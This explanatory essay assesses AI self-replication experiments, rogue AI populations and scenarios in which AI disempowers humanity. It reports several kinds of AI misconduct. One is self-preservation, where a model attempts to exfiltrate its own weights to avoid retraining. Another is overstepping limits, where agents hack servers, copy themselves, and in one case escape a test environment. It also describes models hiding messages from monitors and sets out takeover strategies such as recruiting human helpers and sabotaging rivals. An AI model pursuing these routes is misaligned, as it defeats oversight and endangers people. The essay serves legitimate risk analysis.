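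Hintze also points out that an AI that copies its parameters exactly cannot evolve by natural selection, because the copies don't differ. But Anthropic found that copies can improve by leaving notes for their successors. When instances of Qwen3.5-9B did this, the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, gave its agents a harder task than Anthropic did. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), each agent had to find a weakness in a website on another machine, take control of that machine and install a working model on it. The researchers had planted one easy weakness in each site and left out the defences a real company would have.

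Success rates rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded in none of its 47 attempts, while GPT-5.4, released the following March, succeeded in 12 of 36 (33%). The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The table shows how far the models got in the attempts that Air and colleagues counted.

| Model | Released | Attempts | Took full control of the target | Installed a working model |
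|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4 broke in every time, so the later models could not do better at breaking in. They improved at moving very large files, installing software and fixing whatever went wrong. These skills would matter to a rogue AI however it got into a machine, so their improvement is informative even though the weaknesses were easy to exploit.

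The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only about 15% of the total. Excluding refusals makes sense in a test of ability, but the percentages therefore don't show how often a model would complete the task when asked.

Claude and GPT installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rather than copying themselves, because they run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own parameters. To copy itself, a rogue Claude would first have to steal its parameters from Anthropic, which the experiment did not test.

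The open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, using a single data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour. Air and colleagues think the model would also fit on a high-end gaming card. In another run, they started it on a machine in Canada with one instruction and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next target. The researchers had rented all four machines and made sure each copy could find the next target.

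Air and colleagues say that the main obstacle to an AI copying itself outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and have weaknesses that current open-weight models can exploit. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, sounds less cautious in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, saying that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. But his group's longest chain had three copies, and he doesn't say how hard people would try to shut the AI down.

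Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the research has value but that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Other experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

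The size of a model's files is a serious difficulty for a rogue AI trying to copy itself, but it may matter least at companies with chips that could run the model. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. A transfer of that size would stand out at a dentist's office, which seldom has suitable chips, but the companies that have them move files that large all the time. Some of Palisade's agents also worked out, without any suggestion from the researchers, that they could download the parameters from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the machine they were on.

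### The Toronto worm

Palisade's agents attacked one target at a time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested an AI that had a whole network to explore. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses planted in them.

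On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 61.8%. The longest chains reached seven generations. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public after its model's training data ended. Unlike a conventional worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks, it could look for another weakness after defenders patched the first.

The model ran only on captured machines with a suitable chip. Copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines, which let the worm spread to hardware that could not run a model. Guan and colleagues argue that removing a single point of control would not be enough to stop it. But if defenders cleaned up every machine running the model, the copies on weaker devices would have nothing to plan their attacks. The botnet that Bailey expects would have the same weakness, because it would take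 its instructions from elsewhere in the network.

The researchers gave the worm no means of covering its tracks because they didn't want to help anyone build a real one. The results don't indicate how long such a worm would last if it tried to hide and a security team was looking for it. The preprint is still in peer review.

The Toronto and Palisade results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that small models could not complete the task. The help the models received may explain the difference. Palisade split the work between two agents so that neither would run out of room for the information it needed. The Toronto group wrote software that kept records for its model and supplied technical facts that small models tend to lack. Both groups also used AI chips instead of TV boxes. With enough help, some small models can already do what Anthropic expected of them by the end of 2026, but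 only on machines that can run them at a useful speed.

### Earlier tests

Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves have become harder as the models have improved. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran some of the first on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them suitable tools. In a 2025 follow-up, a smaller model succeeded 70% of the time, but it already had access to the machine it was copying itself to.

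RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues developed at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, tests the component skills of self-replication. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining money, computing power and a model's parameters, installing copies, and keeping them running for long periods. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Black and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication.

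The models were good at obtaining computing power, such as by navigating a cloud company's website, but according to UK AISI they struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access. UK AISI also warns that a model that passed every task separately might still fail to do them all in a row. Palisade's results suggest that newer models are much better at installing copies. It is less clear whether they are better at keeping those copies running, because most of the later experiments ended soon after the copying.

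AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy once required stronger safeguards for any model capable of autonomous replication, but the 2026 version dropped this threshold. OpenAI moved self-replication to a category that doesn't delay a release.

An AI that can copy itself may not try to. UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the success rate it measured for self-copying rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Attempts do occur under special conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024, cited in Air and colleagues) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. A criminal could also tell an open-weight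 model to spread to other computers.

### Could an AI take over the internet within a year?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed that AI could take over the internet within six to twelve months. His claim goes far beyond anything in the study Anthropic published a few weeks later. A rogue AI with two million TV boxes and the computing power of five servers would be a nuisance but would not control the internet.

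Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's researchers wrote that autonomous replication might take the form of a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a model that cheats people out of computing credits, or a powerful hacking model that quickly breaks into data centres. Amodei's claim is plausible only for the hacking model.

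The rapid improvement in Palisade's tests gives him some support, as does an incident that Air and colleagues cite, in which Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real weaknesses and got out of its test environment. But such a model would need to obtain its own parameters, find many groups of powerful servers it could break into, and keep using them after their owners noticed the missing capacity. No experiment has tested these steps together.

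The sceptics quoted in the press were mostly responding to Anthropic's study rather than to Amodei, though some of their points apply to both. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a model on cheap televisions is not a major threat in itself and suggested that Anthropic had exaggerated somewhat, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive*, a Romanian article that draws on Reuters. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought that recent progress justified studying the danger but that its probability was unknown. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried because a worm that needed no central service would be considerably harder to stop.

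Anthropic filed to go public soon after the study appeared, and Engadget raised the possibility that the study was marketing. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies are worried about one another's recklessness. The motive doesn't affect whether the measurements are right. They show that several of the necessary skills are improving fast, but they aren't enough to predict when an AI might take over the internet.

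### Lasting while people search

Anthropic says a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off, but might spread slowly, with "a doubling time of days", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. If the copies doubled every three days when left alone, people would have to find and remove about a fifth of them every day to stop their number from growing. The average copy would then last a little over four days.

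Whether people could do that depends on where the copies are. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would be too slow. But an AI that fills a company's most expensive chips might be easier to notice than an ordinary intruder. Few people ever inspect a TV box, but their internet provider can see its traffic. Anthropic suggests that providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict them to a short list of safe websites until they fix the problem, an approach that worked well against the Mirai malware. Britain has already banned easily guessed default passwords on such devices. Bailey expects the defence against AI worms to consist mostly of familiar measures like these, which are hard to get people to carry out.

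Researchers have measured very little of this contest. *RepliBench* includes tasks on keeping access to computers, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process periodically scales down the services that an agent has started. This test comes closer to active removal than Palisade's experiments did. But the process doesn't investigate, trace payments or call the police, so an agent could outlast it and still be easy for people to catch.

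The evidence on whether AI agents could resist their own developers is less alarming than the evidence on copying. METR found that the agents AI companies had in February and March 2026 could not have withstood a high-priority company effort to shut them down. David Rein, who looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic, found several that a model could exploit, but he also found that models were very bad at parts of the job. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, they often tried to hide secrets from the AIs monitoring them by writing in Base64, a standard encoding that the monitors could read just as easily.

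Current AI systems can copy a model to other machines when the machines are suitable and poorly defended, and some open-weight models can copy themselves. Nobody has shown that the copies could cover their own costs, stay hidden and recover from losses for months while people worked to remove them. An AI would have to do all of this to be uncontainable by police and cloud providers acting together, and a high score on a copying test is weak evidence that it could.

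None of the experiments measured whether a model could disempower humanity. A model that passed all of them would have shown that it could occupy other people's computers, which ordinary worms have done for decades without AI. Two such worms did serious damage in 2017 but came nowhere near disempowering humanity. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year.

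## What would an AI need in order to disempower humanity?

To disempower humanity, an AI would have to overcome human resistance or make it pointless, and then keep things that way permanently. This is a harder task than that of malware like WannaCry and NotPetya, which did damage without anyone having to obey it. Accounts of how disempowerment might happen differ on what the AI would need beyond survival. In some, it needs an enormous workforce; in others, a devastating weapon; and in others, only a trusted position inside a company or government.

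### A workforce of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by force of numbers. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He considers only whether the AIs would succeed if they tried, and leaves aside whether they would want to.

His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He imagines an AI, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training this AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run a single copy for

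10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

This is about 317 million years, so the same computing power could instead run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky writes that this workforce would be over 1,000 times as large as the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times as large as the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% as large as the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, so he thinks there might soon be billions of them.

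A rogue population could have the AI's parameters, so it would need no more computing power to run each copy than the developer does. But it would lack the computing power used for the 10^30 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so running 317 million copies at once would take roughly 32 million H100s. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of two million cheap Android devices would have the output of about 40 H100s. The table shows the effect of this shortage and of changing Karnofsky's assumptions.

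| Who runs the copies | Operations available in a year | Operations per second for each copy | Copies running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with Karnofsky's figures | 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| Developer, if each copy costs ten times as much to run | 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| Developer, if training takes a thousandth of the computing power | 10^27 | 10^14 | 317,000 |
| Rogue population on two million cheap devices | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10^14 | 400 |

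The bottom row is a high estimate of the rogue population, because it leaves out the difficulty of fitting a human-level AI onto such devices. The row above it shows a weakness in Karnofsky's argument. If human-level AI takes little compute to train, its developer will start with an AI workforce the size of a large company's, too small to rival human civilisation. The developer could buy more hardware, but that would take time.

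A large population is also not enough to conquer the world. Indonesia, for example, has about 280 million people and could not do it. Karnofsky's copies would have some advantages over Indonesia, since each might have the skills of a scientist, software engineer or financial trader, and he assumes they would all work towards a single aim. But they would still be programs on servers that people could switch off.

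Karnofsky therefore adds a requirement for an "AI headquarters", meaning property where AIs can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. They might get it by recruiting people to rent it for them, by threatening a political leader, or by deceiving a company about what its own servers were doing. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. So his AIs have to become very hard to shut down, but most of the work in their plan comes afterwards.

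Karnofsky argues that AIs held by many companies and governments would not keep one another in check, as some expect, if they had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate with one another. For a rogue population of 400 copies, whether other AIs would cooperate with it matters more than anything in the calculation. The hundreds of millions of copies working legally for companies could side with the rogue copies, in which case humanity would face the army that Karnofsky describes, or they could obey their owners and oppose the 400.

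### How much of an advantage is enough?

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, is the most demanding standard. Because an AI could do terrible damage with much less, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes the weaker standard of a major strategic advantage, one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts an event as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least ten million people.

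A major strategic advantage is by definition enough to cause a catastrophe, but it is not normally enough to disempower humanity. Ten million deaths, the threshold for a catastrophe, would be about 0.12% of the world's population. The Covid-19 pandemic probably killed more people than that, and humans continued to govern themselves.

Sotala describes an indirect way the weaker advantage might lead to the worse outcome. A catastrophe could disrupt institutions and make it harder for countries to plan and cooperate, which could contribute to another AI project going wrong on a larger scale. This is plausible, but it requires a second AI with the abilities the first one lacked.

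An AI doesn't need complete domination to disempower humanity. If it killed everyone and destroyed itself in the process, it would never dominate anything, but humanity would still have lost its future. Disempowering humanity therefore takes more than a major strategic advantage, but an AI that does not need to survive its own attack could do it with somewhat less than a decisive one.

An AI would not have to be superintelligent to have such an advantage. Sotala points out that it would only need to be good at whatever the attack required, such as manipulating people, hacking or biological warfare. How good it would need to be depends on the defences, so the same AI might be dangerous in a world with poor pandemic monitoring and fairly harmless in one with good monitoring. It also depends on the AI's position, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without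 being especially intelligent.

An AI might attempt a takeover before it was likely to succeed. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. Each would risk losing to the other by waiting, so each might act early, even with a slim chance of success. An attempted takeover would therefore be poor evidence that the AI was capable of succeeding.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

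Vermeer, who examined nuclear pulses and internet shutdowns, also led a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

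Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't be enough to wipe out humanity. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total. Even if an AI launched them all at the places with the most to burn, the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. A nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

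Vermeer and his colleagues were more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But they concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost 100% lethal, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they heard what was happening, which the AI would have to infect or kill in some other way.

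According to the study, ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. People make more plastic than that every year, but an AI would have to organise production of the gases without international monitors noticing.

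The team concluded that an AI could not cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without people to support it, because it would still have survivors to kill after society began to collapse.

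A rogue population of AI copies might have practice at hiding, which would help with the third requirement. But being hard to remove from home computers would not give it a missile or a chemical factory, and the copies would still depend on human electricity companies.

The study's standard, extinction, is stricter than disempowerment, since people could survive and still have no say in their future. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response to the study, argues that an AI that had already taken control could take its time killing people. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Communities that hid from a pandemic would be a much smaller obstacle to an AI that had centuries to look for them.

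Humanity might lose control long before anyone tried to kill everybody, so the study's finding that extinction would be difficult to cause is not reassuring. The study is still relevant because an AI would have to gain control somehow. Its second and third requirements, control of physical systems and help from people, probably apply to almost any violent takeover.

### Running the world without people

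An AI that killed the people who run power plants and chip factories would also destroy itself unless it could replace them. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the power stations that supply them need fuel and repairs. Chips eventually fail, and new ones come from factories that rely on mines, shipping, specialised chemicals and some of the most complicated machines ever made. A self-sufficient AI would have to do all the work of meeting these needs without human labour.

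An AI could replace the human economy gradually. Without power its servers would stop in hours or days, but their chips might last for years. The AI could therefore begin with only enough robots to keep a few power stations and data centres running, and build the rest of its industry before the chips wore out. The robots would wear out too, so they would have to be able to build and repair more robots.

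Nobody knows how far away such robots are. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, collected in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described how production might grow from 10,000 robots a year. Hjalmar Wijk asked whether current robots might be too clumsy for the most important steps in making more of them. If so, he said, human engineers might need a decade or more to reach even 10,000 good ones a year. Kokotajlo, who said he was not an expert, replied that software was the main problem, because engineers had probably already built a hand as dextrous as a human one, although only as an expensive prototype. He thought the robots would need to replace only factory and construction workers, so they could be slow at some tasks, need frequent charging and wear out after a year.

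If robots last for one year and factories make 10,000 a year, there will never be more than 10,000 of them working. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, alone has more than 70,000 employees. Kokotajlo expected production to grow very quickly, so this isn't a permanent limit, but it suggests that an AI would need an established robot industry before it could do without people. People would presumably notice that industry, but they might build it themselves because robots that can do factory work are worth a lot of money.

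An AI would not need to be self-sufficient to disempower humanity if it left people alive and made them work. But it would need to control its workers reliably for as long as it depended on them, because a strike by power station workers could shut it down for good. An AI that did not care about its own survival would not need self-sufficiency for its own sake either, although RAND's study implies that it would have to last long enough to reach the final survivors.

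### Robots and pathogens

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a much shorter route. In its scenario, somebody releases a single capable AI agent without safeguards. The agent hacks into humanoid robots, makes a mixture of biological weapons and uses the robots to spread it. Humanity is then too weak to respond, so the agent can take its time rebuilding the world's infrastructure under its own control.

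Hendrycks and colleagues describe the sequence as straightforward, but it assumes at least six things:

1. The agent stays free for long enough to prepare.
2. There are many robots capable of delicate work, and the agent can take control of them without their owners or manufacturers stopping it.
3. It can design pathogens that work as intended.
4. The robots can make the pathogens in large quantities and spread them before anyone understands what is happening.
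5. The survivors are too few or too disorganised to fight back.
6. The remaining robots can keep the agent's power and computers running, and repair one another, until it has rebuilt the industries it needs.

Only the first of these steps is about avoiding shutdown. If each step had an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have a 26% chance. At 50% each, it would have less than a 2% chance. Nobody knows the real chances, and they would depend heavily on the agent's ability, because an AI that could manage the biology would probably be good at hacking too.

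Hendrycks and colleagues present the scenario as a simplified baseline and say that other plans might be faster or need fewer robots. This is a fair point, since an AI could choose a plan that its critics had not examined. But most violent plans would still need a way to overcome people physically and a way to manage afterwards. In the scenario, a robot industry provides both. That industry did not exist when they wrote, and they acknowledge that current humanoid robots are rudimentary. Until there are many capable robots, releasing one agent seems unlikely to be enough to disempower humanity by this route.

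### An AI that never escapes

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that a rogue AI must acquire what it needs, which a weak population of AIs might or might not be able to do. A system inside an AI company could have much of it from the start. AI companies might by default give their models enormous freedom internally, with very few controls, according to the participant who warned Wijk that a model might do serious harm without being able to hide.

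This warning is stronger than it may appear, because the system inside the company is the one with access to the 10^30 operations in Karnofsky's calculation. It might also write the company's software, help train its successor and look for faults in the security system meant to contain it. A fugitive copy would have to steal or rent every chip it used, while the company would fund the computing for its own copies.

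A system could also gain control without breaking any rules. Sotala lists three ways for an AI to become autonomous, and escape is only one of them. People could release it deliberately, perhaps because their competitors were doing so or because they trusted it. Or it could remain confined but make the decisions in practice. He imagines a company whose AI officially only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by rejecting it. In one of his scenarios, such an AI steers Google towards more and more power and hides code in Google's products that sabotages rival AI projects, until Google dominates the world and the AI effectively directs Google.

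Google's managers could switch the AI off at any time, but the company is doing extremely well.

### Losing power gradually

Sotala's adviser is still a single system with a plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI escaped, no AIs conspired and AI abilities never increased suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all, however imperfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but they think it matters more that these systems have always needed people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has been fairly stable for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because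 somebody needs their work.

Suppose that AI can do nearly all of this work more cheaply. Companies that insist on human workers and managers lose business to those that do not, so wages fall, and people spend less unless governments redistribute a great deal of money. A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. The companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and so weaken attempts to protect human jobs. Each of these decisions may be sensible for the person who makes it.

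Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever, through investments or a basic income, but would have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. If they are right, the RAND team was wrong to require that an AI have extinction as its objective, because people could die out from being unable to afford what they need to live.

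Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would not accept gradual disempowerment quietly. He criticizes accounts of it for including only the feedback that makes it worse and omitting feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and open conflict. People react to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has done, so fear of losing power to AI might cause upheaval long before AI could take it. He thinks the future could branch or reverse in ways these accounts do not allow for.

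He is right that organised resistance could change the outcome, but his objection is stronger for the early stages than for the later ones. A strike puts much less pressure on an employer who has already replaced the workers than on one who still needs them. A government that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that losing influence in one area would make it harder to defend the others. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would resist while their work and obedience were still needed. Workers' share of income has stayed stable through many new technologies, which is mild evidence against the gradual account so far, but none of those technologies could do almost every kind of mental work.

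Gradual disempowerment also doesn't fit well with the idea of an AI "capable of disempowering humanity", because no single system would need that capability. An AI that set insurance prices and another that drafted tax laws might each be harmless alone and easy to replace. Humanity could still lose its power to many such systems together, and there would be no single machine to switch off.

### What a test for escape would miss

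Suppose governments agreed to take emergency action as soon as an AI could survive a shutdown effort by police and cloud providers. This rule would require them to act against an AI with 400 copies running on television boxes, but not against a company's AI that ran 317 million copies, wrote its own monitoring software and advised the board, as long as it had never tried to escape. The rule also would not apply to an economy that was slowly ceasing to need people.

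If a model could already use its developer's data centres, its failure on a test of escape would reveal little about the danger it posed. Evaluators would learn more by measuring how much computing power it used for purposes no one checked, whether it could alter the systems that monitored it, and whether it controlled laboratories, robots or weapons.

Governments could also watch for self-sufficiency by asking how long a power station or chip factory would keep running if no staff came to work. Today, neither would run for very long. An increase in that time across many industries at once would be a warning, even if every AI involved was perfectly obedient. For gradual disempowerment, governments could track the share of income that goes to workers, or how often officials overrule an AI's advice. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into estimating how far disempowerment has gone, which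 suggests that nobody yet has a good way to measure this.

A copying test is more convenient than any of these measures because a company can run it before releasing a model. How much power the model ends up with depends largely on what people let it do after release.

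## Could a small rogue AI population grow strong enough to disempower humanity?

A small rogue population would probably not catch up with the companies and governments around it, because they have nearly all the computers and their own AI keeps improving. But it could become dangerous without catching up. The level of ability needed to design a pathogen, for example, does not rise when the rest of the world gets better AI. A rogue population could also gain ground if AI companies paused their work, or if the AIs that people rely on took its side.

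A small rogue AI population might grow by acquiring more computing power, training better successors, adopting models that other people build, or recruiting human helpers. It might also threaten mass harm while still small.

### More computing power

Extra chips would let a rogue population run more copies, run them faster or train new models. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) reviews the ways a misaligned AI might gain power and finds limits on most of them. Chips may be common in an economy that runs on AI, but legitimate users will want them too. An AI that tried to make its own chips would need a factory costing billions of dollars.

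Theft looks like a more promising way for rogue AIs to get computing power. In the 2024 discussion of Segerie's post, one participant suggested that they might end up with more of it than the AI companies, because the companies have to obey the law and a good enough hacker might take over more than 90% of the internet. But most machines on the internet, like the hijacked TV boxes, are poorly suited to running AI. The most useful chips are in data centres, whose owners lose money whenever somebody else uses them and could wipe and restart the machines if they noticed. A rogue AI might take only 1% of a data centre's capacity to avoid notice, but this would limit how much computing power it gained.

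A rogue population might not need a whole data centre, though. Wijk did a rough calculation for a model with 10 trillion parameters, split across 20 rented servers with eight H100 chips each. The servers would have to pass along about 32 kilobytes for every token, so an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second could carry at most 30,000 tokens a second. At half that speed, the chips would run at 20–25% of their capacity. Wijk thought this would probably work but called it borderline. Those 15,000 tokens a second would be enough for 300 copies of the AI producing 50 tokens a second each.

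Twenty servers are not many, and the population could rent them from different companies under different names. The main obstacle would be the same customer checks that would slow its copying.

### Training better successors

The main sceptic in the 2024 discussion, who had also said that a large workforce would expose rogue AIs, doubted that they could keep up with the leading companies' models. They would have to improve just as fast with far less computing power, while people were hunting them. The sceptic thought superintelligent AIs could manage this but AIs of roughly human ability could not.

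Karnofsky's imagined developer used 10^30 operations to train a human-level AI, which would take the botnet of two million cheap devices nearly 800,000 years. A rogue population could avoid most of this computation by starting from an existing model and training it further, and Anthropic's experiment with notes shows that copies can improve at a task without any training. But Carlsmith points out that improvement may also require data and real-world experiments, which more thinking cannot always replace. He adds that an AI could be better than the best individual workers and still lose to a large organisation with the best available technology, including AI that works for it.

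The participant who had warned Wijk about AIs inside companies replied to the sceptic that once an AI can replicate, it needs only a moderately strong ability to improve itself, for instance by training successors, for the situation to look reasonably scary. Evaluators would also struggle to rule out that ability because there are so many ways to improve an AI.

This argument is mostly about what would happen if people wanted to slow AI development. A rogue population that falls behind while companies race ahead might start to catch up when the companies stop. The sceptic answered that a world able to coordinate a big slowdown could also severely restrict rogue AIs, and compared them to North Korea's weapons programme during an arms race between the United States and China. That programme might be a problem, but a smaller one, and the two powers could deal with it if they had already settled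 their own rivalry. The other participant agreed that this reduced the risk but thought that fully cutting off rogue AIs might be considerably harder than slowing companies, which have human employees and are easier to find. This participant guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. Suppose that a rogue population has 0.1% of the world's AI computing power, and that everyone else's stays fixed. If the population doubled its computing power every year, it would need about ten years to catch up. If it also made its algorithms three times as efficient every year, it would need less than four, though it would have to find those improvements without the companies' help. A population of this size would therefore pose little risk during a pause of a year or two. A pause of several decades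 would be much safer if governments could also stop the population from growing.

### Adopting models that other people build

A rogue population could avoid the cost of training by downloading better open-weight models as developers publish them. Segerie gave this argument some weight in his answer to the sceptic. He expected open-source developers to keep finding ways to shrink models and run them across many machines, and a rogue AI could use their work.

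A new model has different parameters and may not share a rogue AI's aims, so the old copies would have to instruct or train it to carry on their work. They would face a version of the alignment problem that AI companies face now. An AI whose only aim was to spread might find this fairly easy, since it could give the new model a short instruction and check whether more copies appeared.

Published models also reach everyone at once, and the leading companies usually have something stronger. Defenders could use the stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before a weaker one was available to attackers, but somebody has to install the repairs. One security practitioner who joined a later round of the debate estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled group for more than a few weeks. The practitioner acknowledged a bias, because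 clients tend to call during a hack. Even so, a rogue population well behind the frontier could find many systems to break into.

Stealing a company's best unpublished model would remove the delay and give the population a model as good as the defenders', though with far fewer chips to run it on. Companies can make theft harder by protecting their models' parameters, and developers can prevent the population from simply downloading their most dangerous models by not publishing them. Neither measure would remove a model the population already had.

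### Recruiting people

People can do things that software cannot, such as open bank accounts, carry boxes, work in laboratories and appear in court. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI could get people to work for it. Wijk thought rogue AIs might recruit people to buy chips from shops, or to set up fake AI companies that could order them in bulk. Some of these people might not know who they were working for.

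Criminals could also sell computing power to rogue AIs. Someone with smuggled chips, electricity and an internet connection could rent out the chips for cryptocurrency, and the police would have to find that person to cut off the AIs' access. This would help the population survive, but its growth would depend on how many criminals were willing to invest in expensive hardware.

Anyone who helps a rogue AI population could also report it. If each of 100 helpers independently had a 1% chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. The AIs could limit what each helper could reveal by organizing them into separate cells, and helpers who believed they were working for an ordinary employer would have less reason to report anything. But a conspiracy to build weapons attracts much more attention than a small business that buys a few servers, so help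 should become harder to find as the AIs' plans become more ambitious.

An AI could instead seek political support. Carlsmith lists lobbying, manipulating public debate and backing particular candidates or dictators among its options. A government might protect a rogue population in exchange for its services, which would give it legal access to chips and make foreign police much less useful against it. This may be the most dangerous kind of recruitment, because a state's backing would make up for the population's small size. However, the government would have to trust an AI it could not direct, and it could presumably get similar services from a legal model that followed its instructions.

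### Natural selection

Segerie argues that a rogue population could grow without planning to. Once people can no longer stop an AI from persisting, he expects selection pressure to eventually push it towards a full takeover. He puts a 60% probability on an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if AIs could replicate, adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will make natural selection a strong influence on AI development, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Natural selection does not require living things. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical response to Hendrycks, sets out three conditions for it from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, some must be better at surviving and reproducing,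 and offspring must inherit the differences.

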